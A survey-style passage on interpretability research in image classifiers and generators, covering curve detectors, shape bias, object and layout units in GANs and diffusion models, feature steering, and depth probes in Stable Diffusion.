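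To see how orientations are divided among the neurons, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of them. As a photograph turned, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. Each neuron's activation forms a bump when plotted against orientation, and the bumps together cover most of the circle.

The remaining arguments concern the weights. A neuron in this layer adds up the outputs of earlier neurons within a window of 5 by 5 positions:

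$$a = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k}\sum_{p} w_{k,p}\,h_k(p) + b\right)$$

Here $h_k(p)$ is the output of earlier neuron $k$ at position $p$, $w_{k,p}$ is its weight and $b$ is an offset. The most important inputs are line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. For an earlier detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, so a matching piece of curve at any point on the arc raises the later neuron's output. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

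Suppose the arc covers five positions, each with a weight of 0.4, and the offset is −0.5. A curve that matches at all five gives 5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. A straight line that matches at only two gives 0.3. A curve bending the other way activates the detectors with negative weights, and ReLU turns the negative total into zero. The real weights follow this pattern, with the arc rotated for each orientation.

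The curve detectors feed neurons in the next layer for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect of curve detectors. This evidence comes from reading the weights, so it is weaker than evidence from switching the detectors off and measuring the effect on the later neurons.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the circuit. They used a small program to set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying the trained weights. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations, but worked less well with colours and textures. The researchers had evidently understood the geometry, but their version lacked a good part of what makes the trained neurons work on photographs.

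### The missing orientations

The bumps leave two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. "Double curve" neurons in the same layer help fill these gaps. Each responds to two very different orientations, which makes these neurons likely candidates for superposition.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder with eight features for every neuron on the branch of mixed3b that contains most of the curve detectors. Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that those neurons didn't cover.

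Double-curve neuron 359 split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on feature use. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened.

That result gives Gorton's suspicion limited support. A higher penalty favors shorter descriptions, so the result shows that two single curves describe the activations more briefly, but not that later layers treat them separately. Showing that would require finding a later neuron that uses one of the curves but not the other.

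Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. Autoencoders trained on the whole layer showed that many features are spread across several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the curve branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so the first autoencoders probably missed some features.

Fel and colleagues found a continuous loop in the same network, which suggests another way to describe the curve detectors. If orientation is a position on this loop, the neurons and Gorton's extra features are both samples of it, and a missing curve detector is a stretch of the loop where no neuron has its peak response.

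### Hard cases for "this neuron detects curves"

Neuron 379 fires at about 11% of positions, mostly weakly. To find out what these activations represent, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron fired on each. The patches with strong activations were nearly all curves, while those with weak activations were a mixture. When the labels were extrapolated to the full dataset, most curves appeared to excite the neuron weakly or not at all, though the researchers attributed part of this to labelling mistakes.

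They argued that activations should count in proportion to their size, because stronger activations affect later layers more. By that measure, a hundred activations of 10 matter as much as five activations of 200. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

The other 45% is harder to interpret. The researchers traced many of those activations back to the earlier neurons that had caused them, and found faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. After hundreds of patches, Cammarata had started to see afterimages of curves, which probably made the task harder. But the check is partly circular, because it builds its picture from the neurons that feed neuron 379. Those are mostly line and curve detectors, so the picture would tend to show something curved whether or not the patch contained a curve.

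In a cleaner test using drawn angles, the neurons responded when one side of an angle lined up with part of their preferred arc, more strongly when both sides did, and more strongly still as the researchers rounded off the corner. They also respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. A curve detector therefore measures how closely a shape resembles a particular arc, and a corner can resemble it a little.

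Curve detectors respond more strongly when small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, as in wheel spokes, clock markings and fur. The researchers suggested that the network might also use these detectors to find fur, but they had several other explanations and no favourite. Gorton found a clearer mixture in neuron 376, which responds to boundaries, but more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and one for the edge of fur.

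Some neurons only look like curve detectors. Neuron 406 in the next layer seems to detect upward curves, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better label. Even the real curve detectors are fragile, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve can move their activation by several standard deviations. The description "detects curves" fits their strong activations well but is somewhat less accurate for weaker ones.

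### Do generators have curve detectors?

Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). They say their evidence that the same units form in different networks is anecdotal. None of the studies described here has run these tests on an image generator.

Curve detectors would be useful to a diffusion model, since estimating the noise along the rim of a cup is easier if the network represents which way the rim bends. The closest evidence for such detectors is the pretzel block that Fel and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion XL. But that block represents a type of object, and it could vary a pretzel's twists without any general unit for curves.

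A proper search would present drawn curves at several noise levels, because a neuron might respond to them only once the outline has emerged. With a generator, unlike a classifier, researchers could also raise a candidate neuron's activation at one position during denoising and check whether a curve of the right orientation appears there, whatever the picture shows.

### The cue-conflict test

The standard test for whole shapes gives a network a picture whose shape and surface texture suggest different answers. The best-known example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one photograph so that its fine patterns match those of another. According to Kim and colleagues, the set contains 1,280 pictures in 16 categories.

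The score, or shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the pictures that a network assigns to the shape's category and $n_t$ those that it assigns to the texture's. Other answers don't count. If a network picks the shape 30 times, the texture 70 times and something else 100 times, its shape bias is 30%.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image classifiers on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time on average. Standard classifiers usually favoured texture, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs chose the shape about 21% of the time. The finding became famous because it suggested that classifiers recognise a cat largely by its fur.

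Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, gave the same test to image generators. A diffusion model doesn't name things, so they added noise to the test picture and had the model remove it with the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", then again with "elephant", and so on through the categories. The category whose reconstruction came closest to the original was the model's choice:

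$$\tilde y = \arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde x_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde x_\theta$ is the reconstruction and $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ falls from about 0.5 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.03 at $t = 0.5$, so lightly noised pictures mostly determine the decision. The score therefore depends on both the generator and this scoring rule, and it doesn't identify any unit inside the generator that represents shape.

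Google's diffusion model Imagen scored 99% on this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 93%, and Parti, which produces pictures token by token, scored 92%. Individual people scored from 92% to 99%, so all three generators are within the human range.

Much of the apparent gap between CLIP and the generators disappears when both use the same prompt. As a classifier, CLIP scored 57% with the usual average of 80 prompts, but 80% with the single "bad photo" prompt used for the generators.

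### Noise, blur or learning to generate

Jaini and colleagues suspected that generators rely more on shape than on texture because they are trained on noisy pictures. Pictures have less contrast at fine scales than at coarse ones, so added noise hides the elephant skin before it hides the outline. A network trained this way might learn to rely on whatever is still visible.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, proposed a simpler cause. Jaini and colleagues had used only Imagen's first stage, which works on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking a picture that far removes much of its texture before the model does anything. The two groups report these scores, with accuracy measured on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise altered pictures:

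| Who or what chose | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 21% | 56% |
| The same design, noise in training only | 57% | 57% |
| The same design, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |
| OpenCLIP, ordinary pictures | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% |
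| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% |

The noise experiment used an ordinary classifier. Jaini and colleagues emphasise the rise from 21% to 78%, but the classifier that scored 78% also received noisy pictures during the test. Noise in training alone raised the score to 57%, a large increase but still far below the generators. The 78% may be the fairer comparison, because a diffusion model also works on noisy copies when it classifies. But then some of the preference for shape comes from hiding the texture during the test, not from anything the network learned.

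Parti is a problem for this explanation. Its training doesn't involve removing noise, yet its score is almost the same as Stable Diffusion's.

Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, without changing the model. Blurring raised its shape bias from 60% to the human average. Its mistakes also fell on the same pictures as people's more often than Imagen's did. With blurred test pictures, an older ResNet classifier scored 80% without retraining, slightly above the noise-trained one.

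People in these experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and Wolff and colleagues calculate that human vision loses fine detail in much the same way in so short a time. Part of people's apparent preference for shape may therefore come from the brief viewing time.

This explanation is enough for Imagen. But Jaini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti on pictures of 256 by 256. Both sizes are larger than the usual 224 by 224, and enlarging a picture doesn't remove its texture. Stable Diffusion's encoder may smooth away some of the texture, but Wolff and colleagues didn't test either model in their main experiments.

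To isolate the effect of learning to generate, the network, the data and the input all have to stay the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with a network that can serve both purposes. It produces a score $f_y(x)$ for each category $y$, and the researchers use the scores in two ways:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}$$

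The first formula gives the probability of each category, as in any classifier. The second measures how probable the picture is. With two categories, scores of 3 and 1 give the first category an 88% chance, and so do scores of 6 and 4, but the second pair makes the picture about 20 times as probable. Training can therefore optimize both quantities, balanced by a weight $\alpha$ that ranges from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure generation.

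Shape bias rose steadily as Chang Ortega and colleagues shifted training from classification towards generation, and reached about 70% in the best mixed networks. The purely generative network never learned categories, so its score is unreliable. The researchers also adjusted test pictures slightly to make them more probable under the network. This weakened the fine texture and increased the number of shape choices, except in the pure classifier, where it had almost no effect.

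Their explanation is that a classifier can succeed using only a patch of fur, while a generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the outlines that connect its parts. The experiment is the best evidence that learning to generate matters in itself. However, its networks score below the 92–99% of the large generators and are not diffusion models. The high scores most likely have several causes, whose relative importance differs between Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti.

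### What the test counts as shape

Kim and colleagues found faults in the test that affect all of these scores. Style transfer often leaves one of the two cues unrecognisable. When the researchers asked 88 people to identify the cues, agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If people can't make out the elephant skin, they will answer "cat", so the human score of 96% is weaker evidence that people prefer shape.

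The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises the shape or the texture at all. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet classifiers choose from all their categories, the classifiers picked the shape's category for 4% of the pictures, the texture's for 21%, and neither for the rest.

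Networks that did well on the test's shape cue for a given category also tended to do well on edge drawings of that category, but not on silhouettes. A high score may therefore come from recognising short pieces of contour, which is closer to what curve detectors do than to recognising a whole shape.

The background also affects scores on the test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version with the texture removed from behind the object. Ordinary models' scores rose about as much as they would have with special training on restyled pictures, although a good measure of shape should hardly change when the object keeps its outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the 2019 finding altogether, using controlled suppression of features to study which ones classifiers rely on.

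The generators performed less like people in other tests. All three did considerably worse than people on rotated pictures, and Jaini and colleagues noticed that the models also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. Their ability to recognise a dog's shape seems to depend on the dog being the right way up.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion models used as classifiers with OpenCLIP on a benchmark for reliance on backgrounds. The diffusion models lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP because they relied heavily on the background and less on the object. A generator can therefore favor an object's shape over its texture and still depend on the background.

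## Objects and layout: what is settled first and in which layers

In the cue-conflict test, the network only has to name the one object in each picture. A generator drawing a room from the prompt "an armchair beside a lamp" has to produce an object (the armchair), a layout (lower right, turned towards the lamp) and a surface (red velvet, say, since the prompt doesn't specify one). It could represent all three together in one internal unit, or separately in different units, at different denoising steps or in different layers. In Stable Diffusion, the layout settles in early denoising steps and the look of surfaces in later ones, but the separation between layers is less clean.

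### Matching neurons to objects in a GAN

An early systematic search for object units in a generator came from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*. They used GANs that each produced one kind of scene, such as living rooms, churches or conference rooms. The researchers enlarged each neuron's map of values to the size of the picture and marked the area where the values exceeded a threshold. A separate network, trained on photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects, marked the tables, sofas and so on in the generated picture. The overlap score is called intersection over union (IoU):

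$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the area where the neuron is active and $B$ is the area labelled "table", both totalled over many generated pictures. Suppose a picture has 100 squares, the neuron is active on 30, the table covers 40, and the two areas overlap on 20. Together they cover 50 squares, so the score is 20/50, or 0.4. A neuron active on only 12 squares, all on the tabletop, would score 12/40, or 0.3. A moderate score can therefore mean that the neuron represents part of the object.

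In the dining room GAN, one neuron matched tables with a score of 0.34, regardless of their colour, material, shape or the viewpoint. In the living room GAN, one neuron matched sofas with a score of 0.29. In total, 31 of the 512 neurons in the dining room layer matched tables or table parts, and 65 of the 512 in the living room layer matched sofas.

A GAN makes its picture in a single pass, so any order in how it builds the picture has to appear across its layers. The living room network had 14 convolutional layers. Almost no neurons in the first layer matched anything, apart from two that matched the ceiling. Many neurons in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, the neurons mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

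### Switching trees and doors on and off

A neuron might be active wherever there is a tree without having anything to do with drawing it. Bau and colleagues therefore forced sets of neurons to zero or to a fixed high value, and measured the average causal effect:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{off}})]$$

The quantity $s$ is the share of pixels that show the object. If trees cover 30% of the picture with the neurons forced on and 5% with them forced off, the effect is 0.25 before adjusting for how common the object is.

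In the church GAN, switching off the tree neurons removed trees but left the buildings intact. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports that removing the 20 neurons with the best tree scores cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also contribute to trees.

How completely an object disappeared depended on the scene. In conference rooms, switching off 20 neurons removed most people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network never learned to treat these objects as optional, because nearly every conference room in the training pictures has chairs.

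The most informative result came from switching on the 20 door neurons. The researchers forced them to the same value at a single position in different church pictures. A door appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and its size, angle and material matched the building. Nothing happened if the position was in the sky or on a tree. So these neurons represent something like "door here, if possible". The researchers set the door's position by choosing where on the map to activate the neurons, and later layers determine whether the door appears and what it looks like. How those layers suppress a door in the sky remained an open question.

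### The layout at the first denoising step

A diffusion model can spread the same decisions over dozens of steps. Tinaz and colleagues looked for them in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. At each of these, they recorded what three blocks of the U-Net added to the activations: one at its narrowest point, one just before and one just after. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for every combination of block and step, using 200,000 prompts. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at a position. With the prompt supplied, the features accounted for only 37% to 65% of the variation in the activations.

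To name the features, the researchers generated another 40,000 pictures and ran them through programs that tag, locate and outline objects. A feature got an object's name if its active area overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. Many features got several names, so the researchers averaged the names' standard word vectors, in which words of similar meaning lie close together, to get a single vector for each feature.

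To predict where the church will be in the finished picture, they took the strongest features at each position, looked up their vectors, and marked the positions whose vectors were close to the vector for "church". At the first step, the input is pure noise and the network's estimate of the clean picture shows nothing recognisable, but predictions from the narrowest block already overlapped the final objects with an average IoU of about 0.26 over 5,000 new prompts.

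The score of 0.26 needs careful reading, because a prediction that marked the whole picture would also score 0.26 for any object that fills 26% of it. The example masks are more persuasive, because they put each object in roughly the right area. The scores had levelled off by the middle step, partly because the reference outlines were imperfect and sometimes worse than the predictions. The masks still became more specific after that. At the last step, the mask for a church left out its doors and windows, presumably because features for doors and windows had replaced the church features there.

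Some features were active only in a corner or along one edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these are artifacts of the autoencoder rather than units that represent position alone. The autoencoder has to use a fixed number of features at each position, and when there are not enough useful ones, it may use these to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Moving objects early, changing style later

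Predicting the layout doesn't show that these features control it. For a test, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by changing the block's update $\Delta$ at each position:

$$\tilde\Delta[i,j] = \begin{cases} \Delta[i,j] + \beta \sum_{c} f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter} \\ \Delta[i,j] - \sum_{c} f_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The vectors $f_c$ are the directions of all the features named after the object, and $\beta$ is the strength, which the researchers scaled to the size of the feature activations at each position. For ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, they used a segmentation program to check whether the object's centre fell in the correct quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

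For style, they added one feature's direction at every position. They counted an edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the words associated with the feature. They also measured how much each edit changed the picture overall, using a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical pictures.

| Stage of denoising | Object in the right quarter | Style edit succeeds | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Overall change from the style edit |
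|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle edits mostly left objects in place while turning the picture into a cartoon or a painting. Late edits altered only fine texture. These late edits had a 78% success rate, but any gain counted as a success, however small, and an edit with no consistent effect would probably pass about half the time. One of the three "styles" was beach scenery, which is closer to content.

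The layout test set the edit strength to 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for late ones, which gave the early edits a large advantage. Stronger middle edits might have moved more objects, although the ones used already distorted the picture. The late stage also covers only a fifth of the process, while the early and middle stages cover two fifths each. The order is believable, but the 80% and 35% figures don't measure how much harder it becomes to move an object.

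One of the failures shows that the network doesn't fix layout and object identity at the same time. During the middle stage, the researchers strengthened the book features in the top left of a picture that contained a large book and a teacup. The large book stayed where it was, and the teacup turned into a book. By then the network had fixed the teacup's position and approximate size, but it could still change what the object was.

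Part of this order probably follows from the noise itself, which leaves the early steps little but large shapes to work on. By the middle, the partly cleaned picture already contains a pale blob where the armchair will be. A network trained to remove noise will treat that blob as part of the picture and clean it up, whatever a researcher adds to one block. The U-Net's shortcuts also carry information around the edited block. (Depth gives a similarly early signal, described in the next section.)

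### Following one feature through the steps

Using separate autoencoders for different steps makes it hard to say when a feature starts to matter, because each autoencoder has its own list of features. The feature for sea and sand is number 524 at the middle step, and its closest match at the first step is number 2,366. Tinaz and colleagues had to match such features by how similar their names were. Yeung and colleagues instead trained one autoencoder on whole trajectories from Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampled at six of the 50 steps.

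Simply joining the six activations together works badly, because most of an activation carries over from the previous one. Their solution was to fit a linear prediction from each sampled step to the next, and train mostly on what the prediction misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at sampled step $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the fitted weights and offsets. Suppose one number in the activation is 2 at one step, and the fit predicts 1.8 at the next. If the actual value is 2.5, the autoencoder receives the difference, 0.7. The fit's predictions accounted for about two thirds of the variation after the first sampled step.

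With this change, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at one of the five transitions between sampled steps, compared with 4% without it. To test whether this timing is meaningful, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known points. They then guessed the switch point from the transition at which the five most changed features usually act, and were right 60% of the time. With the ordinary trajectory autoencoder, they were right 25% of the time, which is chance.

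The study provides less evidence about when each concept settles. The activations fall into a short early phase of about 10 to 15 steps and a much longer one in which they differ mainly in scale. This fits the idea of an early layout stage. Of three illustrated features, the early one covered a broad area and the middle one covered grass, but the late one responded to objects, namely necklaces on display busts. If small objects can still take shape near the end, the sequence "layout, then objects, then texture" may be too simple. Yeung and colleagues leave the meaning and causal role of the features open.

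### Composition, detail and colour in different layers

SDXL Turbo is a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL that can make a picture in one step. When it does, the network has to settle layout and surfaces in the same pass. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the four of the model's eleven transformer blocks that affected the picture most. They then switched features on and off to infer what each block does.

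They also built a benchmark from just under 300 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". Both pictures in a pair start from the same noise, and a segmentation program outlines the relevant region in each. They rank the features by how much larger each feature's share of the activation is in one region than in the other. They then subtract bunny features and add pig features while the model generates the bunny picture. Counting how many of the chosen features come from each block is another way to study what the blocks do.

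| Block | Position in the U-Net | Role found by hand | Edits that drew most on its features |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Just before the narrowest point | Composition | None |
| mid.0 | The narrowest point | Unclear | None |
| up.0.0 | After the narrowest point | Local detail | Adding, deleting or changing objects, content and pose |
| up.0.1 | After up.0.0 | Colour, texture and style | Colour, material, background and style |

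The results agree well for the last two blocks but not for composition, because the benchmark rarely selected features from down.2.1. One likely reason is that the two pictures share their noise and nearly all of their prompt, so they usually share a layout and there is little composition to transfer. The count also measures how active the features were, not how much they changed the picture. Still, the evidence for the composition block's role comes mainly from manual experiments.

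More recent work suggests that this block also represents what an object is. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) starts from a name, such as "horses", and looks for the smallest set of features that represents it in SDXL Turbo, whereas most researchers find a feature first and then look for a name. The method ranks features by how much more active they are on horses than on other objects, then trains linear probes to separate patches of horse from background in the same pictures. It keeps the shortest list whose probe is at least 95% as accurate as one that uses every feature. In preliminary tests on 20 kinds of object, features from down.2.1 worked better than those from the other blocks. So object and layout seem to share a block, while colour and texture come later, much as in the GAN.

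Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a similar progression. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) gave the model real photographs with some noise added and an empty prompt, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations, averaged over all image positions. On photographs of pets, features at the narrowest point grouped animals that stood in similar positions. Features two blocks later picked out breeds such as the Samoyed, and those in the block after that responded to textures such as grass. However, the narrowest point already held some information about breed. A small classifier trained on its activations named the breed correctly 70% of the time, compared with 89% at the breed layer.

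The best layer for distinguishing objects depends on the photographs. On Caltech-101, where the categories are as different as elephants and sailing ships, the features most specific to one category were at the narrowest point, while the breed layer had features for sketches or white backgrounds. A coarse shape is enough to distinguish an elephant from a ship, but not one terrier from another. The best noise level also depends on the photographs. Breeds were easiest to separate in almost clean pictures (step 25 of 1,000), while the Caltech categories were easiest at step 200. A claim that a layer represents objects therefore has to specify how finely the objects are distinguished. Kim and colleagues measured what a classifier can extract from existing photographs, so their results don't show when the breed is settled during generation.

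### Do the findings carry over to diffusion transformers?

Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts in diffusion transformers, because the task of removing noise is the same. This expectation is reasonable but mostly untested. None of the studies here used a diffusion transformer to repeat the test of moving an object to another quarter of the picture.

In Peebles and Xie's class-label transformer, Kim and colleagues found the most breed-specific features in the middle blocks, so the rise and fall with depth also appears there. They didn't find the features for similarly positioned animals that they had seen in the U-Net. When they reduced the activations to their three main directions and displayed them as colours, the U-Net's maps showed clear regions for parts of the scene, while the transformer's colours were blended. They take this to mean that the transformer holds less local information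 about space. However, three directions are only a small part of an activation, and the transformer must represent positions somehow to draw a picture.

Yeung and colleagues ran their timing test on the same model, switching the class label at one of three points. Their method identified the switch point correctly 62% of the time from five features, compared with 54% for an autoencoder shared across steps and 33% for chance. When both methods were limited to five features and couldn't use the size of the change as a clue, they performed equally well. Features in a transformer therefore carry some information about time, but this doesn't establish that the transformer settles layout first.

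Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a much larger transformer with 12 billion weights. In their first autoencoders, more than 99% of features were dead, meaning they never activated. Most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an autoencoder can score well by capturing only those. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally brought the share of dead features below 30%.

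To name the features, they gave the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash pictures with each feature's active areas painted blue. The model wrote a description, then judged whether other pictures matched it. By this measure the features were easier to interpret than the network's MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The result supplies a small piece of the evidence missing from the argument over Cammarata's essay, but it covers only one layer at one noise level.

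Another method scored about as well as the sparse autoencoder. It builds its list of directions from actual activations and needs minutes of computing time instead of a long training run. The researchers noticed that its features tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's more often represented objects such as hats and faces, a difference that similar scores can hide.

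Adding a feature to FLUX often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt already suited it. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but did nothing with "A person". The door neurons likewise had little effect in the sky. Shabalin and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on pure noise, so their results can't show what is settled first.

### Single features and simpler methods

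Surkov and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoder's features with two ways of editing pictures on SDXL Turbo that avoid the effort of training an autoencoder. One transferred individual neurons. The other replaced everything a block had computed inside the bunny's outline with what it had computed inside the pig's. For the same amount of change to the picture, the autoencoder's features brought it closer to the intended edit in every category except deleting an object, where the object often just moved somewhere else. But replacing everything was highly effective, and the more features the researchers transferred, the closer their own method came to it. The main advantage of features is that a researcher can transfer a few and leave the rest.

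In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much one feature can do in diffusion transformers. They trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations using only 1.5% of its features, probably for the same reason as in FLUX. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a useful list of concepts.

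D-Scope represents each feature by an average vector instead of a written name. It takes the 64 picture patches that activate the feature most, converts them into vectors with a network that, like CLIP, places pictures and text in a common space, and averages the results. When a user types "red dress", D-Scope finds the feature whose average is closest to the text. That search may return a feature for dresses, so the better version subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and searches with the difference. On SANA-Sprint, the subtraction increased the average gain in similarity to the request from 0.022 to 0.031.

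For comparison, Xu and colleagues generated the picture again with the desired change in the prompt and used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. A single feature from the best autoencoder achieved 86% of that direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro. These are best-case figures, because they chose the strength that gave the highest score for each picture.

Rewriting the prompt achieves a similar gain on SANA-Sprint without access to the network's activations, but it also changes the rest of the scene. The perceptual distance outside the target region was 0.39 with a new prompt, 0.15 with the difference in activations and 0.17 with the best single feature. The effect of a feature for red is thus no more confined to the dress than that of the cruder difference in activations, even though the program adds both only inside the dress's outline. The researchers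 get that outline by running a segmentation program on the original picture, so they supply the location themselves. Their 1,000 test cases cover colour, material, texture, local appearance, and local state or geometry, and none involves moving the dress.

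## Depth, surfaces and shading: reading a scene's physical properties out of a generator

A red dress in a generated picture has a colour, a material and a place in the layout. It also hangs at some distance from the camera, its folds face different ways, and some of them catch more light than others. Intrinsic images are maps that record such physical properties for every pixel. Research on generators mostly deals with four of them:

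- Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface visible at that pixel.
- Surface orientation is the direction the surface faces, recorded as an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it (the surface normal).
- Albedo is the share of light the surface reflects, however it is lit.
- Shading is the variation in brightness caused by how light falls on the surface.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Barrow and Tenenbaum.

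A picture contains only colours, and these don't determine any of the four maps. To a good approximation, the brightness of a matt surface is the product of its albedo and its shading:

$$I = A \times S$$

A pixel's brightness depends on both the surface's reflectance and the light falling on it, so a brightness of 0.4 could come from a pale wall in dim light (0.8 × 0.5) or a darker wall in bright light (0.5 × 0.8). Distance is also ambiguous, because a one-metre chair two metres away fills the same part of the picture as a two-metre chair four metres away. Only expectations about the world, such as that chairs are rarely two metres tall, can settle such cases.

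A generator produces both the scene and the picture, so it doesn't have to recover one from the other. It could compute the geometry first and derive the colours from it, as graphics software does, or it could produce plausible colours without any internal representation of the scene.

### Linear probes on Stable Diffusion

A linear probe is the least intrusive way to look for such a map because it leaves the network unchanged. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 15 denoising steps. They removed pictures with offensive content, visible corruption, no real depth (such as comic art) or no clear main object. That left 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

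The generated scenes had no measured depth, so two other networks supplied the labels. MiDaS estimated relative depth, and TRACER outlined the most prominent object. For depth, the researchers fitted a separate probe to every self-attention layer at every step. In the layers that worked best, the activation has 1,280 numbers at each of 16 by 16 positions. The probe therefore has only 1,280 weights, which define a single direction used to predict depth at every position in every picture.

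They scored the object outlines with the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the predicted outline $A$ covers 30 squares, the label $B$ covers 40 and they share 20, the score is 40/70, or 0.57. A perfect match scores 1.

| Source of the activations | Outline score, step 5 | Outline score, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
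| Stable Diffusion's diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The same network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |
| The decoder for latent images | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The probes did nearly as well at step 5 as at the end, although the picture still looks mostly like noise at that point. MiDaS couldn't estimate the depth of one hotel room from the partly denoised pictures until step 11. The decoder's scores show that the latent image contains very little depth information in a directly readable form, even after the last step, so the diffusion network must compute most of it.

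Convolutional layers gave weaker results. They improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 positions, and a small filter therefore covered a large part of the picture. This may be because judging the distance of one spot requires information from the rest of the scene.

All these scores come from the 617 pictures that passed the selection. The network may represent geometry less well in the distorted pictures, which were not scored.

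### Moving objects by editing activations

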